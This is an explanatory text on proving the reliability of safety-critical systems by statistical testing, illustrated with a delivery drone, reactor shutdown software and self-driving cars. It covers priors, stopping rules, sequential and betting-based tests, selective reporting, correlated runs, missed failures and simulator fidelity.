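With a = b = 1, the prior is the uniform one that Breitung and Maes used. The required number of tests is then almost the same as in the zero-failure formula, although the two results mean different things. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, point out that the Bayesian calculation requires exactly one test fewer, 4,602 instead of 4,603 for 99% at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. They suggest that a frequentist without prior information would use the uniform prior.

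The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, is another common choice. It puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, and statisticians like it because it gives consistent answers whether they work with probabilities, odds or some other scale. Under the Jeffreys prior, about 1,920 clean landings are enough to reach 95%, compared with 2,994 under the uniform prior. After 3,000 clean landings, the average failure probability is 1 in 6,002 under the Jeffreys prior and 1 in 3,002 under the uniform prior.

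Both priors are supposed to represent ignorance, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two. The prior matters most when there are no failures, because r is then zero and the numerator in the formula for the average is just a, a number the assessor chose before seeing any data. Halving a then halves the estimate, however many tests the system passes. If ten of the 3,000 landings had failed, the numerator would have been 11 under one prior and 10.5 under the other, a difference of about 5%.

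Statisticians sometimes avoid choosing a prior by letting its parameters shrink towards zero, so that the result depends only on the data, but this doesn't work when no failures have been observed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that the method is reasonable once a few failures have occurred. With none, the updated distribution has an infinite total instead of adding up to 1, so it yields no prediction.

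The way an assessor divides the disturbance space can matter more than the choice between standard priors. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992) developed formulas that combine random test results, prior assumptions and the distribution of inputs. An assessor can use them to revise the estimate when the assumed inputs change, for example when the drone moves from a sheltered town to a windy coast. But Strigini and Littlewood report that, with this approach, the overall estimate becomes more pessimistic if the assessor divides the inputs into types and claims ignorance about each separately.

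For example, if the drone's landings are divided into ten equally common types, with 300 failure-free tests of each, a uniform prior for each type gives an average failure probability of 1 in 302, both for each type and overall. The same 3,000 landings taken together gave 1 in 3,002. The estimate is about ten times higher with separate priors because they assume that a good landing in rain is no evidence about landings in sun. Strigini and Littlewood consider that assumption usually unrealistic, because the same team wrote all the code and different inputs run much of the same code. The opposite assumption, that every landing is equally informative about every other, is also doubtful if strong gusts trigger code that calm air does not.

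In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) class both upper confidence limits and priors such as Jeffreys as pessimistic, and find that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results. An assessor who can justify only some features of a prior can use more cautious methods that assume the worst about the rest.

### What a clean record predicts

The company's customers care less about the failure probability itself than about whether the coming landings will be safe. Bayesian methods can answer this directly. Under the uniform prior, the updated distribution after n clean tests has density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. A system with failure probability p completes m more tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the updated distribution gives

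P(next m tests are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the result is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is very close to one half when n is large. After 3,000 clean landings, the chance of another 3,000 is 50.01%. The fleet described earlier makes 3,000 landings a day, so after a record that meets the threshold at 95% confidence, the fleet has about an even chance of completing its first day without a failed landing.

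Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent result for systems that run continuously. An observer with no prior information would need to see a billion failure-free hours to conclude that a system has a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failure. They also calculated how strong a prior would have to be to make up for a short test. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, a sufficient prior already gives the system a 46% chance before the test begins. The 1,000 failure-free hours raise that chance only to 50%, so the conclusion comes almost entirely from the prior.

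Strigini and Littlewood recommend stating requirements for critical systems as predictions, such as the probability that a given number of future demands will be failure-free. In Bayesian terms, a 99% confidence statement leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is above the threshold, without limiting how far above. A prediction takes those higher values into account. A failure during testing also adds more to the number of tests needed when the requirement is a prediction. Under their uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free tests give 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and an 82% chance that the next 1,000 demands will be failure-free. If one test fails, it takes 6,635 tests in total to restore the 99% confidence and 9,681 to restore the 82% chance.

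### When the required test is too long to run

Testing for very low failure rates can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control system with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies at once cuts the average wait for one failure to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 cuts it to 114 years. A zero-failure test at 95% confidence would take three times as long.

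Butler and Finelli of NASA also checked whether engineers could save time by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives a similar calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

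That is the most favourable case, because even a car much safer than a human driver will eventually be in a fatal crash. If the aim is to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and they really are, 5 billion miles would give only an even chance of success. For an 80% chance, the fleet needs 11 billion. The requirement falls sharply for more common events:

| What the test must show at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
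|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if none occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The number of miles needed to show that autonomous cars are safer than human drivers grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so showing that they are 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that the opposite error, failing to show that a safer car is safer, also leads to deaths because people remain exposed to the risks of human driving. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release and need other evidence as well.

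### Modest targets and faster tests

These results rule out only particular combinations of threshold, confidence and testing speed. The drone's 2,995 landings take less than a day of simulated flying, and testing to a threshold of 1 in 10,000 takes a week. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article, nobody was to assume a failure probability better than 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. Demonstrating that probability at 99% confidence takes 46,050 failure-free demands. A reactor protection system that is needed once a year would never accumulate that many in service, but a test rig could supply them one after another.

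Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing plants with separate safety mechanisms, like the reactor backup described earlier, so that no software needs a stricter target. Industry has not always followed this advice. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) reports that the protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

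The other way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that this can work for systems that act rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one input a month. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because a flight controller has to act about ten times a second, slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and someone or something must also check every output.

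Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. If a simulator ran each 20-second landing in 2 seconds and the company ran 10,000 copies in parallel, it could complete the 3 billion landings needed for a threshold of 10⁻⁹ in a week. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They also rejected an idea others had attributed to them, that no test can support a claim stronger than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the evidence its developers can collect.

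In their view, more computing power shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each run failed. Strigini and Littlewood's guidelines include a correction for an oracle that misses some failures. If the drone company's oracle recognises only 80% of failed landings, a drone at the threshold appears to fail in 0.8 landings per 1,000, and the 95% test needs 3,744 clean landings instead of 2,995. The correction works only if the company knows what share of failures the oracle misses. For a threshold of 10⁻³, it could estimate that share by having people review a sample of failed landings from earlier versions of the software. For a threshold of 10⁻⁹, a single type of failure that occurs once in 100 million landings would put the drone at ten times its limit. If the oracle never recognised that type, 3 billion simulated landings would still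 appear failure-free.

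## When to stop testing, and what to do after a failure

The figure of 2,995 landings depends on the company choosing it before the first landing and keeping to it. A stopping rule states when testing ends and which results count as a pass. The company has to set this rule in advance because the 5% error rate covers every way a bad drone could pass, including any extra chances the company would give it only after an early failure.

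Suppose the drone fails once in its 2,995 landings. A test that allows one failure requires 4,742 landings, so the company runs another 1,747, sees no further failure and reports a pass at 95% confidence. Under this procedure, a drone with a failure rate exactly at the threshold has a 5.0% chance of passing with no failures in 2,995 landings, and a 2.6% chance of failing once by then and not again before 4,742. The true chance of wrongly passing it is therefore 7.6%. If the company would also have carried on to 6,294 landings after a second failure, that chance is 9.4%. If the company is willing to extend the test indefinitely, the drone is certain to pass eventually.

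A plan that allows one failure from the start keeps the rate at 5% because a drone must complete all 4,742 landings to pass, even if it has no failures after 2,995. Some drones with no failures at that point will fail twice in the remaining landings, and the extended test would already have passed them. Stopping early once a drone has failed too often to pass doesn't raise the rate, since it gives a bad drone no extra chance of passing.

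A company that wants both an early finish and a second chance can divide the 5% between them before testing begins. For example, it could pass the drone after 3,505 landings without a failure, which a drone at the threshold has a 3% chance of achieving. If exactly one of those landings fails, it could still pass the drone after 5,165 landings in total with no further failures, which adds 2%. Each route takes more landings than the corresponding single test.

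Robot researchers face the same temptation, because trials on real hardware are slow and they often run only 10 to 60. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two equally good robot controllers. They applied a standard fixed-size test after every trial and stopped at the first significant result, which produced a false winner in more than the nominal 5% of comparisons.

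### The reactor that had to pass 5,000 demands

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear case in which the test could not be extended. The licensing decision for a software-based reactor shutdown system rested on qualitative arguments, but the utility offered the regulator a separate statistical demonstration that the system failed on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. A simulator would produce demands in the proportions expected in real operation, and the system had to handle 5,000 of them without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence.

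A plan that allowed one failure in 6,636 demands would have given the same confidence. But the regulator would not license a protection system with a known fault, however rarely the fault mattered, so any failure meant finding the fault and repairing it. The parties then had to decide what test the repaired system must pass. One proposal was to treat it as new and repeat the same test. This looked cautious because it gave no credit for the demands handled without failure before the fault appeared.

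Littlewood and Wright objected that restarting the test from zero after a repair ignores the evidence from the failure. If the repairs achieve nothing, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test on each attempt, and a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts. The failed attempts are short, since each ends at the first failure. A drone at a threshold of 1 failure in 1,000 landings would need about 19,000 landings on average to complete 2,995 in a row without failure, which is less than five days of simulated flying. If 20 attempts are allowed, a pass supports a bound of only about 1 in 500 at 95% confidence. Keeping the overall error rate at 5% would require each attempt to be twice as long, about 5,990 landings.

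### A rule that counts the failures

Littlewood and Wright's alternative keeps a running total of demands and failures. It starts from a uniform prior on the failure probability p, so after N demands with j failures the updated distribution is proportional to p^j (1 − p)^(N−j). Testing ends when 99% of that distribution lies below 1 in 1,000. This rule depends only on N and j, so the testers can work out the required totals before they begin. The last column is for a requirement stated as a prediction.

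| Failures so far | Total demands for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for an 82% chance of 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

If the system fails at demand 1,000, it needs 6,635 − 1,000 = 5,635 further clean demands under the confidence requirement, which is a harder test than the original. If it fails at demand 1,200, it needs 5,435. (The article gives 5,335, which is an arithmetic error.) If it fails again after another 2,500 demands, for a total of 3,700, it needs 8,402 − 3,700 = 4,702 more.

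A late failure has the opposite effect. If a system fails on the last of its 4,602 demands, the test after the repair requires only 2,033 more, less than half as many as the test it just failed. Littlewood and Wright think a failed test should always make the next one harder, and they prove that the prediction requirement has this property. After a failure at demand 4,602, it requires another 5,079. They consider this a further advantage of stating requirements as predictions.

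In the reactor project, it was convenient to run the demands in batches, one type of accident at a time. The first failure in that order may not be the first in a random order, so the testers have to finish all 4,602 demands before they count failures. If there is one failure, they then run 2,033 more demands.

All these figures assume that a repair leaves the failure probability unchanged. The rule gives no credit for removing the fault, unlike the reliability growth models that Butler and Finelli examined. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that the fault may have contributed almost nothing to the total failure probability. But the rule also assumes that the repair introduces no new fault, which is optimistic. They concede that a bad repair could make the system arbitrarily worse, but they don't model this. An authority concerned about bad repairs could require the repaired version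 to pass the longer of the test given in the table and the full original test. After a failure at demand 4,000, the repaired version would then need 4,602 failure-free demands instead of 2,635.

The rule also permits extensions that raise the error rate. If repairs change nothing, a system at the threshold has a 1.0% chance of passing without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 1.6% if the authority allows one failure and 2.0% if it allows two. Repeating the original test after each failure would raise those two figures to 2.0% and 3.0%. A Bayesian can reply that the updated distribution depends on the results and not on when the testers meant to stop. Betschinske and colleagues report that statisticians still dispute whether this resolves the problem. They point out that anyone who wants a guaranteed limit on how often bad systems pass must account for the stopping rule, whichever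 kind of statistics they use.

### Tests that allow for looking early

Some tests build repeated looks into the error rate. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It compares two exact hypotheses. For the drone, these could be

H0: p = p0 = 1 in 1,000 (unacceptable)

H1: p = p1 = 1 in 10,000 (good)

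After n landings with k failures, the likelihood ratio measures how much better H1 explains the results than H0 does:

Λ = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n−k)

Each clean landing multiplies Λ by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. Let α be the accepted chance of passing a drone under H0, and β the accepted chance of rejecting one under H1. The drone passes when Λ rises to (1 − β)/α and fails when Λ falls to β/(1 − α). Testing continues while Λ is between these two values.

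With α = 5% and β = 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. A drone with no failures passes after 3,210 landings. A failure within the first 57 landings ends the test at once. If a drone's only failure comes later, it passes at landing 5,768. Wald's boundaries are approximations, and the true error rates here are about 5.3% for α and 4.2% for β. Raising the upper boundary from 18 to 20 guarantees that the α error rate stays within 5%.

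In the sequential test, the good drone takes about 3,950 landings on average and passes 96% of the time. The fixed plan that allows one failure and stops at a second takes about 4,600 on average and passes the same drone 92% of the time. For a drone at the threshold, the sequential test takes longer than the fixed plan, about 2,130 landings on average compared with 1,940. Betschinske and colleagues likewise conclude, for road vehicles, that the main benefit is being able to continue after a failure without starting again.

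They also found a mistake in an earlier proposal to use the test for driver-assistance systems. The proposal set one hypothesis at the acceptable failure rate and the other at a worse rate, so the test only distinguished barely acceptable systems from worse ones. This shortened the test but lost the guarantee that a substandard system would rarely pass. To keep that guarantee, neither hypothesis can be worse than the acceptable rate. The choice of the better rate greatly affects how many landings are needed. If the company sets a good drone's failure rate at 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the drone needs 5,777 landings without a failure to pass.

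### Evidence as a bet

Newer methods do away with the lower boundary, so testers can look whenever they like and continue for as long as they like. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use one to decide how large a safety margin a robot needs while it is moving. The method resembles a gambler betting against the claim that the system is unacceptable. The evidence E starts at 1, and for the drone each landing multiplies it by

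1 + b·p0 if the landing is clean, or 1 + b·(p0 − 1) if it fails

where b is the size of the stake. If the drone really fails at least once in 1,000 landings, the bet makes no profit on average. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that E ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The company can check E after every landing and stop the first time it gets there.

In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the threshold p0 is 10% and the stake is one half. Each clean step multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each bad step multiplies it by 0.55, so the evidence passes 20 after 62 clean steps in a row. The ordinary zero-failure formula requires only 29. It is the special case of the new method that uses the largest permitted stake, 1/(1 − p0), on every step. With that stake, the new method also requires 29 clean steps, but a single failure permanently reduces the evidence to zero.

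The table shows how many landings the drone would need in total at a 5% error rate, or nominally 5% for Wald's test.

| Failures so far | Fixed plan for that number of failures | Wald's test | Betting, stake 0.9 | Betting, stake 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,210 | 3,331 | 5,993 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,768 | 5,881 | 7,379 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,326 | 8,432 | 8,765 |

The fixed plans are shortest, but the company has to choose one row of the table before it starts. With the other methods, it can move down the table as failures occur. A company unsure which stake to use can run several and average their evidence values. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that such an average is itself valid.

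The betting method requires only that an unacceptable drone has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each landing, whatever has happened before, so the landings need not be independent. Reaching 20 is therefore evidence only that the risk was below the threshold at some point during the test. The risk may have risen since, so Trakas and colleagues add a buffer to their margins.

Published savings from sequential testing can be much larger than the drone's. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared two versions of a robot controller on a towel-folding task, where they succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. Sequential methods detected the difference after 17 to 23 trials of each version. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 70% over fixed-size tests, partly from scoring how much of a task the robot completed. These experiments compare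 controllers that fail often and differ widely. No method could separate two controllers that placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. For a drone with a clean record, no valid test at a 5% error rate can finish before landing 2,995, because a drone at the threshold has more than a 5% chance of reaching any earlier landing without a failure.

### How a clean result can be worthless

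These guarantees hold only if the assessor sees all of the testing. Suppose a drone whose failure rate is at the threshold makes 20,000 simulated landings and fails about 20 times. Its longest run without a failure will average about 3,500 landings, so the company can often pick out 3,000 clean landings in a row and present them as a test. The company could also run the same test on five slightly different versions and submit whichever passes. If all five are at the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Engineers can produce the same result without intending to deceive, if they rerun a test after each small change and file a report only when it succeeds.

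Discarding runs can make an unsafe drone look safe. A drone that fails in 1 landing in 200, five times the permitted rate, will fail about 15 times in 3,000 landings. If the engineers attribute each failure to a simulator fault and delete the run, the record will show no failures. Some deletions are legitimate, because simulators do go wrong, but engineers tend to look for simulator faults only after a crash. The company should write the rule for excluding runs beforehand and apply it without knowing how the landing ended. Even then, if the simulator breaks down mostly in strong gusts, the exclusions will remove the hardest landings, so a cautious assessor counts unresolved runs as failures.

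A standard set after the results can also guarantee a pass, as the cut-off age did for the age-estimation software. The drone company could do the same by setting the permitted distance from the target just beyond its worst landing, or by running 1,000 clean landings and then claiming that 1 in 300 had always been the acceptance threshold. The bound of 1 in 300 may be sound, but the threshold has to depend on how much harm people will accept. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that if developers must fix their settings before a zero-failure test, someone must also define what happens when the software fails it.

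An assessor therefore needs the history of the testing as well as its final result:

- a dated plan, lodged before the first run, with the software version, threshold, operational profile, definition of failure, stopping rule and procedure after a failure;
- every test campaign on this version and earlier ones, including abandoned campaigns and the reason for stopping each;
- a numbered log of all runs, so that a deleted run leaves a gap;
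- every excluded run, with its outcome and the reason for excluding it;
- every repair, with the code that changed and the number of runs since.

For simulated tests, the assessor can go further and run the tests directly. A simulator usually generates its gusts and sensor noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed reproduces the same landing. If the company hands over a frozen copy of the drone's software before the assessor draws the seeds at random, the company cannot pick favourable landings or tune the drone to them. Nobody can replay a real flight this way, so for outdoor tests the assessor has to compare the numbered log with independent evidence of each flight, such as battery records and air-traffic data.

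## Checking the assumptions behind the calculation

An assessor who has the complete test history must still check whether the formula applies to it. The drone's 3,000 failure-free landings support a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence only under certain conditions. IEC 61508 sets five conditions for the statistical testing of functions that act on demand. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) explains how a reactor protection system meets all five, which is harder for the drone to do.

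| Condition | Reactor protection system | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tests have the same distribution as real demands | Engineers list the events that trigger a demand, such as a pump failure, and estimate how often each occurs | The company has to know how often gusts and obstacles occur in customers' gardens |
| Runs are independent with respect to the cause of failure | The software resets after each shutdown, so it always starts from the same state | The simulator may reuse wind patterns, and real weather lasts for hours |
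| A reliable mechanism detects failures | Every simulated accident should shut the reactor down, so a missed shutdown is obvious | A good landing can take many forms |
| There are more than 100 tests | The target requires thousands | 3,000 |
| No test fails | After a failure, engineers correct the software and start again | No failure so far |

Runs and failures are easy to count in a log. The minimum of 100 runs is low, since 100 runs without a failure support a bound no tighter than 3%. The other three conditions are harder to check, because a test that violates them can produce the same failure-free record as one that meets them.

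### When the tests differ from real use

Suppose strong gusts occur in 20% of real landings but in only 2% of the simulated ones, and the drone can fail only in gusts. Then only 60 of the 3,000 simulated landings are relevant. Sixty landings without a failure put the failure probability in gusts below about 5%. The correct bound for all real landings is 20% of that, or about 1%, which is ten times the bound the company calculated. If the simulator never produced a gust, the test gives no useful bound, because the drone might fail in every gust and therefore in one real landing in five.

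The company will not usually know which conditions cause failures. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives a correction that assumes the worst case. It divides demands into classes, where class i has n_i clean tests, makes up a share p_i of real demands and has an unknown failure probability q_i. The expected number of failures in the tests is then n_1q_1 + n_2q_2 + …. A clean record is compatible with any values of q_i that keep this sum at or below ln(1/α), which is about 3 at 95% confidence.

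That 3 works like a budget. A failure probability of q_i in class i uses up n_iq_i of the budget and adds p_iq_i to the failure probability in real use. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class with the most real use per test, which gives

failure probability ≤ ln(1/α) × the largest value of p_i/n_i

For gusts this is 3 × 0.2/60, or 1%, and for calm air it is 3 × 0.8/2,940, or 0.08%. The bound is the larger figure, 1%. The company did not need to know that gusts were the problem to calculate it. A test that doesn't match real use multiplies the bound by the largest ratio of real share to test share, which here is 20% to 2%, or 10. The 3,000 landings therefore give the same bound as 300 in realistic proportions, made up of all 60 in gusts and 240 of those in calm air. The opposite mismatch raises the bound much less. If gusts made up 20% of the tests but only 2% of real landings,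 the bound would rise to 0.12%.

Underestimating how common a class is raises the bound most when that class has few tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 clean tests cover five classes, and the rarest class has six tests, or 0.2%. If its real share is 10.2%, the bound rises from 0.1% to 4%. Another 300 tests of that class would prevent this rise, but underestimating a different class's share by ten percentage points could still raise the bound by a factor of 2.3. With 300 extra tests in every class, or 1,500 in all, the bound stays at 0.1% whichever class proves to be ten points more common than expected. The drone company could allow for gusts in up to 20% of landings by adding 540 landings in gusts to its original 3,000.

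The correction works only if the tests in each class resemble the real demands in it. Sixty landings in the mildest gusts classed as strong are poor evidence about landings in the worst gusts. The company can find such mismatches by putting wind sensors in a sample of gardens and comparing the readings with the simulator's winds.

Reporting results by situation also shows where evidence is scarce. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain by conditions such as rain, wind and time of day. They keep a separate Bayesian estimate for each combination and weight the estimates by how often each combination occurs. On a system that detects people and vehicles in camera images, this revealed situations where the system performed poorly and gaps in the data, neither of which was visible in the pooled failure rate. With a uniform prior for each situation, the drone's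 average failure probability would be 1 in 62 in gusts and 1 in 2,942 in calm air. Weighting these by how often each situation occurs in real use gives 1 in 286 overall.

### When one run repeats another

Suppose the company's 3,000 landings were 100 batches of 30, and the landings in each batch had the same garden and wind and differed only in a little sensor noise. Once the first landing in a batch succeeded, the other 29 were almost certain to succeed too. The assessor should then count 100 tests, which raises the bound from 0.1% to 3%.

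When failures occur, this kind of dependence makes them cluster. When there are no failures, the assessor has to look for other signs, such as repeated seeds in the log or robustness values that barely vary within a batch but differ widely between batches.

Runs can also depend on each other when nobody has copied anything. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe several ways in which this happens. A failure may corrupt the software's memory and make the next run more likely to fail, or the weather may worsen over the course of a flight. They use a simple model with two unknowns: x, the probability that any given run fails, and λ, the probability that a failed run is followed by another failure. If the runs are independent, λ equals x. When x is small, the chance of n clean runs is roughly

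e^(−(1 − λ)nx)

so n runs are worth only (1 − λ)n independent ones. If λ is 90%, failures come in bursts of ten on average, the 3,000 landings are worth 300, and the bound is 1%.

At the extreme, λ is 1 and the runs either all succeed or all fail. The chance of a clean record is then 1 − x, however long the test lasts. A hypothetical assessor can illustrate an odd consequence of this possibility. The assessor is 75% confident that the drone is good and fails in 1 landing in 10,000, and 24% confident that it fails in 1 in 1,000, with independent landings in both cases. The assessor assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that each landing has a 1 in 1,000 probability of failure, but the test landings all succeed or all fail together.

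| Clean landings | Confidence that the drone is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 96% |
| 5,500 | 97.5% |
| 30,000 | 79% |
| 50,000 | 34% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% |

At first, clean landings are evidence against the possibility that the drone is bad and its landings are independent, so confidence in the drone rises. But even a good drone should fail about ten times in 100,000 landings. If it never does, the more likely explanation is that something about the test prevents failures from appearing. For example, the simulator may be producing only easy landings, or the oracle may be missing failures.

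Salako and Zhao obtain the same pattern using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the worst about everything the assessor cannot justify. In one of their calculations, a system passes 100,000 tests without failure. The 99% bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. It rises to 0.1, about 2,100 times higher, if the assessor is only 0.35% confident that they are positively correlated.

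Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a perfect system would also run indefinitely without failure. If the invented assessor were 75% confident that the drone never fails, confidence would level off at 98.7%. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for the software of a self-driving car.

An isolated failure can restore confidence, because a record containing both failures and successes rules out the possibility that all runs succeed or fail together. As further clean runs accumulate, weaker forms of correlation also become less plausible, and confidence can eventually approach certainty. This requires a much longer test, and each failure lengthens it further, especially if the failures are consecutive. However, if the assessor began with at least as much confidence in positive correlation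 as in the system meeting its developers' target, isolated failures reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and no further testing can raise it. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to gather enough other evidence before testing starts.

These results assume the most pessimistic beliefs that an assessor's evidence allows, so they overstate the danger if the assessor can justify more favorable ones. In the drone example, 3,000 clean landings are still evidence of safety. The company should check directly whether something other than safety explains the clean record. It could run an older version of the software, with a known failure rate, through the same simulator. If that version also produced a clean record, the test would be missing failures.

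### Missed failures and incomplete logs

If the oracle recognises only 80% of failures, the earlier correction raises the bound after 3,000 clean landings by a quarter, to 1 in 800. The company can measure the oracle's detection rate by planting failures in the recordings. If the oracle catches all 100 planted failures, then by the rule of three it misses less than 3% of failures, at 95% confidence, and the bound grows by only about 3%. The combined claim is then guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence, because each of the two calculations has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

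The planted failures have to resemble real ones. An oracle that checks only for collisions might detect every planted crash but fail to flag a landing in a pond.

Even if the oracle catches every failure, the log may not record what kind of failure each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue or to intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by not intervening when it should (a false negative). Suppose the drone has a similar monitor, and that a good one makes an error in 1 landing in 10,000, nearly always a false alarm, and misses a real danger in only 1 landing in 10 million. One unspecified error in a log of 3,000 landings would be unremarkable, since a good monitor has a 26% chance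 of making at least one error in that many landings. But it has only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of missing a danger in that many, so if the error was a missed danger, the assessor should doubt that the monitor is good.

Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a monitor errs no more than about once in 10 billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in some weaker bound. In their first scenario, where the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of failure-free decisions whether or not the log would have recorded the type of failure.

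In the second scenario the monitor reaches the required 95% and then fails once. The number of further clean decisions needed to restore the 95% depends on the log and on the assessor's prior beliefs:

- If the log omits the type of failure, the number is finite and levels off, however long the monitor had run before it failed.
- If the log gives the type, and the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type, the number keeps growing. After about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions and one failure, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more, roughly a thousand times as many as with the less detailed log.
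- If the log gives the type, but the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of clean decisions is enough. A good monitor might then be one that never makes this type of error, in which case a single such error proves that this monitor is not good.

Surprisingly, the less detailed log gives the more favourable result even though all of these calculations use conservative Bayesian inference. The method guarantees a worst case only for the evidence the assessor includes, so its result can still be optimistic when the data are coarse. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst case for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest confidence. For two unlabelled failures, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

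The infinite requirement is the least realistic of their results, because evidence from similar monitors will often justify a minimum rate for each type. Recording the type is still good advice, but it takes work. If a monitor aborts a landing and the drone stays safe, that does not show the abort was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct from the sensor data what would have happened without the abort, so the log must include that data, the software version and the conditions.

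### Whether a simulated landing counts as a landing

All 3,000 landings took place in a simulator, so the bound applies only to the simulated drone. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish simulators harsher than reality, which waste engineers' time with false alarms, from gentler ones, which produce false confidence. If the drone simulator reproduces only half of the real failure probability, the bound for the real drone doubles to 0.2%. If its lidar model ignores rain, the 3,000 landings without failure set no limit on the probability of crashes like those of the Amazon drones.

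Zhao and colleagues propose a test of whether a simulator is good enough for estimating risk. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α. The simulator passes if, with confidence above 1 − α, the failure rates estimated from simulated and real tests differ by less than ε. In their example the "failure" is a near miss, ε is 2 percentage points and α is 5%. They treat the difference between the two rates as normally distributed, with standard deviation

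√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

in the first round. They then calculate how much of that distribution lies within 2 points of zero.

| Round | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Confidence that the difference is under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 17 in 500 (3.4%) | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83%, fails |
| More simulated tests | The same 17 in 500 | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91%, fails |
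| Improved simulator | The same 17 in 500 | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95%, passes |

The improved simulator then runs 50,000 tests with 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulator's near-miss rate. Since the simulator has only been shown to be accurate to within 2 percentage points, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

The 500 road tests account for 86% of the variance in the first round. Even with unlimited simulated tests at the same rate, the confidence would have risen only from 83% to 85%. The second round did better mainly because the simulated rate happened to be closer to the real one. The procedure also lets a tester try again until the simulator passes, which raises the chance of approving a poor simulator, just as repeated tests raise the chance of passing a bad drone.

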